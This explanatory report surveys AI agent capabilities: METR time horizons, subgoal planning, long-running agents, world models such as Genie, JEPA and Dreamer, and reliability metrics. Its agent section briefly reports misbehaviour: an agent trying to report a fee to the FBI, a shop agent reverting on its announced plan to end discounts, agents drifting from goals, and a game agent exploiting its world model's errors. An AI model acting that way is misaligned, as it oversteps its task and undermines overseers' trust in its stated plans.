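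By then, METR's tasks could no longer measure the newest models reliably. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November it therefore published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That puts the horizon near the top of Cotra's range, although the tasks have changed since her forecast.

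Written reasoning seems to account for much of this length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the same model at roughly 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour, when it has to answer with a single token. This estimate assumes that the model would fail every task in ten imaginary tests of two hours or longer. Without those tests, it rises to 150 minutes. The tasks also differ from METR's, so the comparison shows only that the model is much more limited without written reasoning.

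METR's trend is more certain than its individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) calculated in March that using other reasonable curves would also change the results, lowering recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raising 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of the human times for the November tasks are estimates, because few people have spent weeks on a task for METR.

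A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that the difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

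A larger question is how closely the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's tasks are clear and self-contained, and a program can score most of them. The people METR timed knew as little about the project as a new contractor would, so they took longer than an experienced employee would. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and the use of everyday software. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

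OpenAI's data on its own staff suggest a much shorter horizon. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company's agents could act as a research intern, carrying out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. A sequel in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), examined where the agents performed unevenly. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at around three hours or less, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

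The gap is wider if an agent has to be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the task length at which their agents succeed 80% of the time. By Faisal's account, Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

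These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from general benchmark scores instead of measuring them. Critics also objected that some tasks employees assign may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a file. If that were true of 15% of requests, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the estimated horizon would fall sharply for reasons unrelated to planning. Still, the 46% figure does not depend on Naam's method, and both companies' data indicate that agents are dependable on messy work for minutes or hours, not weeks.

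### Why subgoals help

Even perfect execution would not make long planning easy, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. With ten choices at each of 12 steps, there are 10^12 plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would take over 11 days to try them all. If a planner already knows four subgoals, each three steps after the last, it can solve each part separately:

4 × 10³ = 4,000 possibilities

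The same computer would need four thousandths of a second. In general, dividing a plan of n steps, with b choices at each step, into m equal parts reduces the number of sequences to search from bⁿ to m × b^(n/m).

Finding the subgoals takes extra work, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose the planner has 100 candidates for each of the three intermediate subgoals, with the final goal as the fourth. Searching three steps ahead from the start and from each of the 300 candidates takes 301 × 1,000 = 301,000 checks, about three million times fewer than 10^12.

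It is hard to produce a short list that contains good candidates. The student in Hassabis's Davos example can plan a degree around "pass the second-year exams" without deciding what to do each morning, because that subgoal leaves out details that hardly affect the later stages. A planner needs to describe the future at this level, estimate whether each subgoal is achievable, and recognise when it has achieved one. It also has to notice when subgoals interact. For example, a student who meets the first subgoal by spending all the tuition money in the first year can't achieve the others.

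Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave this idea a mathematical form in 1999. They defined an "option" as a way of acting, together with the situations in which an agent can start it and a rule for when to stop. A planner can then treat "walk to the station" as a single choice. Their theory covers how to plan with options, but someone or something still has to supply useful ones.

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows how subgoals can help. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points, so random play almost never earns a reward. DeepMind's Atari agent, which learned many other games well, scored zero. In 2016, Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues split the agent into two levels. The upper level chose an object on the screen to reach, and the lower level learned to reach it and earned a reward for doing so. Their agent learned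 to collect the key and open a door. But the researchers had told it that objects on the screen made good subgoals, which a general planner would have to discover for itself.

Language models have made it easier to find subgoals for familiar kinds of work, because their training data contains a great many plans. A model can immediately suggest sensible stages for building a website or organising a conference. It is less clear that it can find good subgoals for a project unlike anything in that data, or detect when a standard plan does not suit a particular case. One way to test a proposed subgoal before acting is to simulate its consequences with a world model.

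### Agents that run for weeks or months

In 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a long video game, *Pokémon Blue*. The agent took 813 hours to finish it, and about 406 hours on a second run with an improved set-up. According to Google's report on the model, once the agent's history exceeded about 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. False information could also get into its list of goals. At one point it kept looking for tea to give to a guard, though that item exists only in later remakes of the game. A false goal is worse than an ordinary mistake because the agent can carry out every later step correctly and still make no progress.

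The start-up Andon Labs built a simulated business to measure such failures. In its Vending-Bench test, from February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing five runs with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. But its worst run ended with $476. In the failed runs, agents often assumed that an order had arrived before it had, then stopped running the business. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The researchers found no clear link between these failures and when the agent's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause.

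A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and includes dishonest suppliers. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ended the simulated year with $5,478, while GPT-5.1 ended with $1,473, partly because it trusted suppliers too readily and paid one that had gone out of business. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 the following February. Agents were completing the year and improving quickly, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The leading models of late 2026 may come closer.

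Real customers were harder to deal with than simulated ones. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800. The agent ignored a $100 offer for a $15 six-pack of soft drinks, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. When an employee questioned the discounts, it announced a sensible plan to end them but went back to offering them within days.

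Agents have done better on large programming projects, where tests can show whether the work is right. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. Carlini chose the goal and built the tests. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke something that already worked, so the agents were near their limit.

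The programming company Cursor found in January 2026 that agents worked better in a hierarchy. At first, hundreds of agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners explored the code and created tasks, sometimes starting other planners for particular areas, while each worker completed one task without thinking about the rest. These agents wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week and spent more than three weeks rewriting part of Cursor's own product. Outside programmers found that the browser's code did not compile at first, so the number of lines is a poor measure of quality. Cursor still had to restart the agents periodically because they drifted from their goals.

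These experiments last for weeks or simulate a year, but few of the decisions in them take that long to show results. An agent running a vending machine can profit by repeating the same cycle of ordering, pricing and restocking each week, and an agent working on a compiler gets new test results within minutes. Both can do well without ever accepting a loss now for a gain several years later.

### Choosing goals over months and years

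People still make the long-term decisions at the companies that use agents most. OpenAI said in September that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or stop. This could reflect caution as well as the models' limits, but METR's November tests suggest the limits are real. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it cannot yet say how fast models are improving at them.

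Models run into trouble on tasks much shorter than the years Hassabis spoke of, such as designing an evaluation, and the trouble seems to come more from the lack of a checkable answer than from the length of the work. Both are problems for reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts with clear results. A five-year plan produces one result after five years, with little indication of which early decision caused it. Reinforcement learning also usually gives distant rewards very little weight. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that DeepMind's Atari agent used, a reward 1,000 steps away has 0.004% of the value of an immediate one.

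Hassabis's claim is therefore out of date if it refers to hard reasoning, and is becoming out of date for long, well-specified tasks with good tests. It still holds for choosing goals, and for keeping to them or revising them sensibly when results are slow and ambiguous. No one has shown that AI can make good plans lasting many years, or measured how badly it does.

People can imagine and pursue a goal ten years away, as Hassabis says, but they are often wrong about how to reach it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, reported in 2023 that of the more than 16,000 in his data, only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. A fair test would compare an AI's results with these, not with an ideal planner's.

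Such a test would be slow. If METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from one working week, it would reach a working year in mid-2028 and four working years in early 2029. To confirm the four-year figure directly, METR would need people to spend four years on each task, and laboratories would replace the model many times before the first person finished. Luck also has a large effect on long projects. To distinguish reliably between a planner that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50%, researchers would need almost 400 projects for each.

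Simulations are faster, but they test only how well an agent plans in the world the programmer imagined. Historical cases have real outcomes, though a model may remember them from its training data. Researchers could avoid that by training a model only on text from before a certain date, much as Hassabis proposes for his Einstein test, and asking it to plan from that date. They could then compare its forecasts with what happened, but they could not observe what would have happened if a company or government had followed its plan.

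## World models

A planner that sets subgoals still has to judge whether each step would work. AlphaZero could do this because its programmers gave it the rules of chess, but nobody can write out the rules of a kitchen or a building site. A world model is a network that learns such rules from experience. In its basic form, it predicts the next state of an environment from the present state and an action:

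next state ~ p(next state | present state, action)

The prediction is a probability because the same push may tip a glass over or only slide it along the table. The state can be an image or a list of numbers that describes one. By this definition, a program that continues a video clip without accounting for actions is not a world model, though companies often call it one. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the term now stands for everything that existing AI lacks. It also traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out alternatives.

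### Trying out actions in advance

Suppose a robot has to push a cup 30 cm across a table. It considers several sequences of pushes, and the world model predicts where each would leave the cup. The robot picks the sequence that ends closest to the target, makes only the first push, looks at the result and plans again.

Looking again matters because the model is never quite right. If a robot plans to move a cup 30 cm in three equal pushes, but the table is slippery and the cup slides 20% farther than predicted, it will overshoot the target by 6 cm without looking. A robot that looks after every push would shorten the second planned push to 9 cm and the third to 7.2 cm, and overshoot by only 1.4 cm.

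An agent can also practise inside the model before it acts. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term "world model" with an experiment of this kind in 2018, as Google's *Ask a Techspert* recounts. They trained a network to predict what happens in a video game where the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely on the network's predictions. At first the agent learned to exploit the network's mistakes, moving in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predictions more random so that no trick worked reliably. After that change, the agent averaged 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one.

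Three lines of research have since taken the idea in different directions.

| | Genie | JEPA | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google DeepMind | Yann LeCun and colleagues | Danijar Hafner and colleagues |
| What it predicts | Video that people can watch | An abstract description of what comes next | A compact code that it can turn back into video |
| Main use | Worlds for people and agents to explore | Choosing an action at the moment of acting | Training an agent in imagination |
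| Known training data | 30,000 hours of platform games, for the first version | Over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot recordings, for V-JEPA 2 | 2,541 hours of Minecraft, for Dreamer 4 |
| Recent version | Genie 4, October 2026 | LeWAM, October 2026 | Dreamer 4, September 2025 |

### Genie and interactive video

The main difficulty in learning a world model from internet video is that the recordings do not show which buttons the player pressed. Jake Bruce and colleagues at DeepMind solved this in the first Genie, an 11-billion-parameter model from early 2024. During training, one network received a series of frames and the next frame, and represented the change as one of only eight codes. A second network predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. The code was too small to describe the whole picture, so it came to carry the information that the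 second network could not predict from the earlier frames, which was mostly the player's action. After training, a person could choose a code and see the character run or jump.

To test whether the codes could also help an agent learn, Bruce's team applied them to videos of CoinRun, a game that Genie had not trained on, and trained an agent to imitate the players. With 200 labelled examples to match the codes to real buttons, the agent did as well as one trained on the true actions.

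In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turned a single picture into a playable 3D scene. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, a scene could in theory run for a minute but often went wrong much earlier, and its resolution was 360p, compared with 720p for Genie 3. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and ran in real time at 24 frames a second. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that the model generates each frame from up to a minute of earlier ones. The developers tested their game-playing agent SIMA in these worlds by giving it goals that they did not give Genie, which only simulated the result of each move. Google has said much less about the training data for these two versions than about the data for the original Genie.

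Google announced Genie 4, the latest version, on 27 October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It generates sound, lets users change the scene while it runs, and relies on language models to keep events coherent. According to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames, plans what should happen next and checks that it did. In an experiment with robots, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 received each step as a caption and rendered it.

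Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists some serious limits of the model. Objects can change or disappear, especially in long sessions or after several edits, and the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. (gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) gives two minutes.) Viewers of the launch videos noticed a castle tower change from square to round and a helmet appear on a motorcyclist. An ordinary game engine avoids such errors by storing every object's position and properties. Genie has to infer them again from recent frames, and once it no longer has the frames that showed a locked door, it can only generate a plausible door.

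The rival company World Labs is trying to solve this by working with 3D structure directly. Its paper *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that can turn a few photographs into an explicit 3D scene or a video, although the videos are also limited to a minute.

A minute is enough for some uses. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, adapted Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate rare events on the road, with matching camera and laser-sensor readings, according to *Genie (AI model)*. But a minute is far too short for the kind of planning Hassabis described at Davos. At 24 frames a second, a minute is 1,440 frames and a four-year degree is about three billion, so a system that plans over four years has to leave out almost all of the visual detail.

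### JEPA and prediction without pixels

LeCun proposed leaving out the detail in 2022. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, never tries to draw the next frame. An encoder E turns each image x into a short list of numbers, and a predictor P works only with those lists:

loss = ‖P(E(xₜ), action) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

To generate video of a tree in the wind, a model has to predict the position of every leaf. A JEPA can instead learn an encoding that represents the tree but omits the leaves. A colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains 2.8 million numbers, while one recent JEPA represents a scene with 192.

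But the formula has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives the same list for every image. The prediction is then always perfect, but the model has learned nothing. Early versions prevented this by comparing predictions with the output of a second encoder that changed more slowly. Newer ones add a second condition to the loss, which requires the encodings of different images to spread out in a bell curve of equal width in every direction.

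V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, was the first large test on robots. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their encodings. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms and their movements. The system controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. A person gave it a photograph of the goal, and it searched for movements whose predicted result had an encoding similar to the photograph's.

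V-JEPA 2 placed a cup in the right position in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for a robot model that learned by imitation. Meta also tested Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model, as a planner for the same arm. V-JEPA 2 checked 8,000 candidate movements in 16 seconds, while Cosmos needed four minutes to check 800, so each Cosmos prediction took about 150 times as long. Cosmos never placed the cup correctly. However, people had to give V-JEPA 2 pictures of the intermediate stages in the placing tasks, so it did not find its own subgoals.

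Two models from late 2026 combine prediction with a network that proposes actions, much as AlphaZero's network suggested promising moves. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the world model and this network together, then uses the world model to choose among the proposed actions. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks that involve touching and moving objects, up from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on longer tasks, up from 10.9%. It also planned 32 times as fast. The result supports LeCun's design, but the model still failed more than half of the longer tasks.

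JEPA Dots, from the Chinese company 智澄AI and researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford, adds instructions in words. Picking up a red cup should have the same result whether someone asked for the red cup or a blue one, but a model that mixes the instruction into its view of the scene may predict different results. JEPA Dots therefore keeps the instruction away from the part that predicts. With only 39 million parameters, it completed 84.9% of attempts at 40 simulated household tasks, compared with 82.8% for a larger model, SmolVLA-240M, according to 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026). It had trained on all 40 tasks, so the score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

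### Dreamer and practice in imagination

V-JEPA 2 has to search before every movement. Hafner's Dreamer agents do most of this work beforehand. A Dreamer agent first trains a world model on recorded experience. Starting from recorded moments, it then imagines what would follow if it acted in various ways, usually for about 15 steps, and learns from the results. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come after the imagined steps end:

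value of a state = predicted reward + γ × value of the next imagined state

DreamerV3, from 2023, used γ = 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value, compared with 0.004% for DeepMind's old Atari agent. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In the game Minecraft, it learned without human examples to mine diamonds, which requires a long chain of tools. In 2022, Philipp Wu, Hafner and colleagues had used an earlier version on a real four-legged robot. They put the robot on its back, and within an hour it had taught itself to roll over, stand up and walk.

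These agents had to collect experience by interacting with their environment, which can be slow and dangerous outside a game. Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. Its world model could learn the effect of the controls reasonably well when only 100 of those hours included the players' keystrokes. The agent first imitated the recordings and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

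In the real game, the agent found diamonds in 0.7% of attempts and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. No previous agent had obtained a diamond after training on recordings alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. People playing inside Dreamer 4's learned copy of Minecraft completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best rival model. Dreamer 4 shows that practice inside a world model can produce useful behaviour over a long series of actions, but that this behaviour is unreliable when the model's memory covers less than ten seconds of play.

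### Plausible pictures and physical laws

A world model is useful in new situations only if it has learned how things work, and video that looks right can be physically wrong. In January 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues used a benchmark called Physics-IQ to measure how physically accurate generated video is. They filmed 66 events, such as a ball rolling into a row of dominoes, twice each and from three angles. A video model was given the beginning of an event and had to generate the next five seconds. The researchers compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos. A score of 100% meant that the generated video matched the real one as closely as the two real recordings matched each other.

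The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. The tested models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the test found no link between how real a model's videos look and how well it handles physics, which is a reason for caution in judging Genie 4 from its demonstrations. According to Popular AI, Google published no repeatable physics test with Genie 4.

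Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance tested what video models learn by training them on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. The predictions were almost perfect for new balls at speeds within the training range, but the errors were many times larger outside it, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed this. The models behaved as if they looked up the most similar training example. They matched colour before size, speed or shape, so they could change an object's shape to the one that had always appeared in that colour during training. The models did handle new combinations of familiar objects better when they had trained on more combinations. As the number of combinations in training rose from six to 60, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%.

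Keyon Vafa and colleagues carried out a still cleaner test in July 2025. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where each planet would go next with great accuracy. Newton explained such orbits with a single law:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had found this law, a little extra training should have let it predict the forces on the planets, but its predictions were wrong. When the researchers looked for a formula that described the predicted forces, they got a different meaningless expression for each sample of solar systems. The network had found rules that worked only for orbits, whereas Newton's law also applies to a falling apple.

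Vafa's team gave leading language models the numbers and asked for the missing forces. These models also failed to recover the law from the numbers, although it had appeared many times in all of their training data.

The failure may come from the training method. In 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with three changes. The network predicted exact coordinates instead of choosing from a list of possible positions, learned from slightly noisy inputs, and received only the last few moments of each orbit. With these changes, its internal activity contained the Newtonian force. When given a long history, it instead fitted an ellipse to the path, as Johannes Kepler did. A network can thus find the law if simpler descriptions are unavailable, but Liu's team knew which law they were looking for when they chose the limits.

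JEPAs have done well on one test of physical intuition. The test pairs a possible video with an impossible one, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen, and checks whether the model's prediction error is larger for the impossible one. In 2025, Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues found that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, was correct 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, while models that predicted pixels were close to chance. V-JEPA scored between 60% and 70% on two other benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. Meta then made a harder version of the test with more realistic scenes, on which most models were close to chance and people made almost no mistakes. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in May still found current models brittle.

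Some evidence suggests that video models can do tasks they were not trained for. In September 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the video generator Veo 3 on such tasks by giving it a picture and an instruction. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, up from 14% for Veo 2. But in the May 2026 interview that 凤凰网科技 summarised, Vinyals doubted that video had yet had its "GPT moment", in which a model learns as much from video alone as language models learn from text. He also knew of no test that could show whether a model had learned about gravity from video, since a model also trained on text can repeat an explanation.

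### The disagreement with LeCun

Hassabis and LeCun both want AI that can predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan, but they disagree about what to build it on. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun accepts that language models are useful but denies that they can lead to real intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs, a company to develop world models instead.

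His best-known argument compares a child with a language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each receives 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much. The child has taken in slightly more data in four years, and knows how objects fall and roll without having read anything.

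The calculation is correct, but a byte of vision and a byte of text do not contain the same amount of information. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment before. Video files are small for the same reason, and LeCun's own design relies on most pixels not mattering. People who are blind from birth reach full human intelligence without any visual data, although they learn about objects by touch, which language models also lack.

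LeCun also rejects Google's way of modelling the world. In a September talk, published by 雷峰网 as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he called predicting pixels a false problem. His colleague Pascale Fung argued in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative models. The robot results support them on speed, and Physics-IQ shows that a model can produce good pictures without modelling physics well. But Dreamer 4 learned useful behaviour with a model that can reconstruct video, so generating pixels does not prevent a system from learning to act. Pictures are also useful in practice because people can see and check what the model predicts.

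Hassabis told Stebbings that he bet on foundation models because they had been so successful. Genie 4's design fits that bet, with Gemini supplying knowledge and plans and the video model supplying the scene. LeCun would have to show that a different foundation can match the breadth of these models. His JEPA models have so far controlled robot arms in simple tasks, and none has done anything like general reasoning. AMI Labs may be further ahead than its publications suggest. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, lists it among the companies that disclose little.

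The two designs also overlap in practice. Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and JEPA Dots uses a small language network to process its instructions. If such combinations work best, language models will remain part of the system, as Hassabis says, but LeCun may still be right about which part should predict the physical world.

They also differ on what they are trying to build, though neither position shows which architecture will learn faster. In December 2025, LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist, because people are highly specialised for the physical world and only seem general to themselves. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He argued that no system can be best at everything, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

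### Whether AGI needs to understand the physical world

Hassabis himself objects to relying on text. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026, Semafor's Reed Albergotti asked him whether the path to AGI ran through text-based models that write software and might soon improve themselves. Hassabis answered that a full AGI would also have to "understand the physical world around you", according to the transcript *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). Albergotti took this as a no. A Chinese report on the interview, 凤凰网财经's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), stated more bluntly in its summary that writing code and iterating on text alone cannot achieve AGI.

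This follows partly from his definition of AGI. If AGI includes the physical skill he listed at Davos, a system that cannot control a body is not AGI, however well it writes. He also needs physical understanding for robots and assistants in smart glasses, two products Google wants to sell.

In May, Hassabis said that AI would "almost certainly" need to plan with images as well as words, as people do (Semafor, *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity*). He later called imagination "a type of simulation" at Cannes (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI*). Einstein imagined riding alongside a beam of light before he had the equations, and Hassabis thinks a system without some understanding of "the world of atoms" may be unable to make discoveries of that kind. He connects this to his 2007 research, which found that patients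 with damage to the hippocampus had trouble imagining new scenes as well as remembering old ones.

Text-based systems have repeatedly done things that such arguments seemed to rule out. In January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer that question. Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, needed no knowledge of falling objects. A language model can also predict a collision by writing and running a program that uses Newton's equations and keeps track of the objects' positions.

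Experiments on small models show that a model can learn the structure of a world from text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces. When they changed the encoded positions, the network chose moves that suited the new board. But Vafa's team got a different result in 2024 with a network trained on taxi directions in New York. Its routes were almost always valid until the researchers closed 1% of the streets, which reduced its success rate to about 67%. 蒋 blames the failure on learning from descriptions of journeys instead of from the city itself. The network trained on planetary orbits is evidence against that explanation, because it learned from positions, not words, and had the same kind of failure.

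Text-based progress is therefore good evidence that AI can reason without seeing the world, but weak evidence that it can act in the world without seeing it. Vinyals pointed out that even grasping an object requires very precise predictions of force and movement, and that Google has no data on how an object feels in the hand. Neither a description nor a video of the object contains this information.

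Text and code could still come first if a system became good enough at AI research to design the missing world model itself. Vinyals, who works on self-improving models, sees no conflict between self-improvement and world models, since a model that rewrites itself still has to model something. However, the system would need recordings of robots touching things, and robots can collect those only as fast as they can move.

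## Uneven performance across easy and hard tasks

A system could have a good world model and plan well with it, but still answer the same question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Hassabis told Stebbings that this lack of consistency was maybe one of the biggest problems left. He calls such systems "jagged intelligences". In the December podcast that Versolexis transcribed, he also used the phrase for systems that perform at doctoral level in some fields and below high-school level in others, and at Davos he used it for agents that do most of a task well but not all of it. Researchers therefore test how much a system's results depend on wording, differ between subjects, and change when the system repeats the same task.

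### Measuring wording, subject and repetition

For wording, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a simple ratio, which they cap at 1:

robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on original tasks

An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks as written and 72 after rewording scores 0.9. The ratio compares only totals, so it can miss changes on individual tasks. An agent that solved one half of the tasks in the original wording and only the other half in the new wording would score a perfect 1, even though the result changed on every task.

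Raw scores are a poor way to compare performance across subjects, because 60% is much harder to score on an olympiad paper than on a spelling test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes giving people the same tests and recording the share of people the system beats. A system that beats 99% of people in mathematics and 20% in attention would have a gap of 79 percentage points.

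For repetition, Rabanser's team runs each task several times and calculates

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Take two agents that each succeed in half of their runs. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so p is 1 or 0 every time and its consistency is 1. The other has even odds on every task, and its consistency is 0. A customer could plan around the first agent but not the second.

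Consistency does not measure ability. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of 15 agents completes 16.7% of tasks but has a consistency of 0.80, largely because it keeps failing the same ones. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@5 of almost 100% and a pass^5 of 33%.

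### Rewording a question

In the best-known test of wording, from 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 grade-school arithmetic problems into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o lost less than a point. Adding irrelevant details lowered scores much more, by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by more than 65 for a small Microsoft model. When one problem asked how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five from the total.

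Researchers still disagree about how much changing the names and numbers in a problem affects performance. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) cites the 2024 result as showing that such changes significantly reduce it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed the test and found that for five models the effect vanished under every prompt tested. With only 100 original questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, and the new versions may differ from the old ones in more than wording. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), written reasoning held up better than program code when the names and numbers changed. If a model misreads a problem, a program will carry out the mistake exactly, while a model reasoning in words may still reach the right answer.

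The statistical reanalysis covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The Princeton study is better evidence for more recent systems. Rabanser's team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling and on 26 customer-service tasks. They used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning. GPT-5.5 kept 95% of its accuracy on the reworded tasks. The 15 models ranged from 76% to 96%, and the model with the highest overall reliability kept only 84%.

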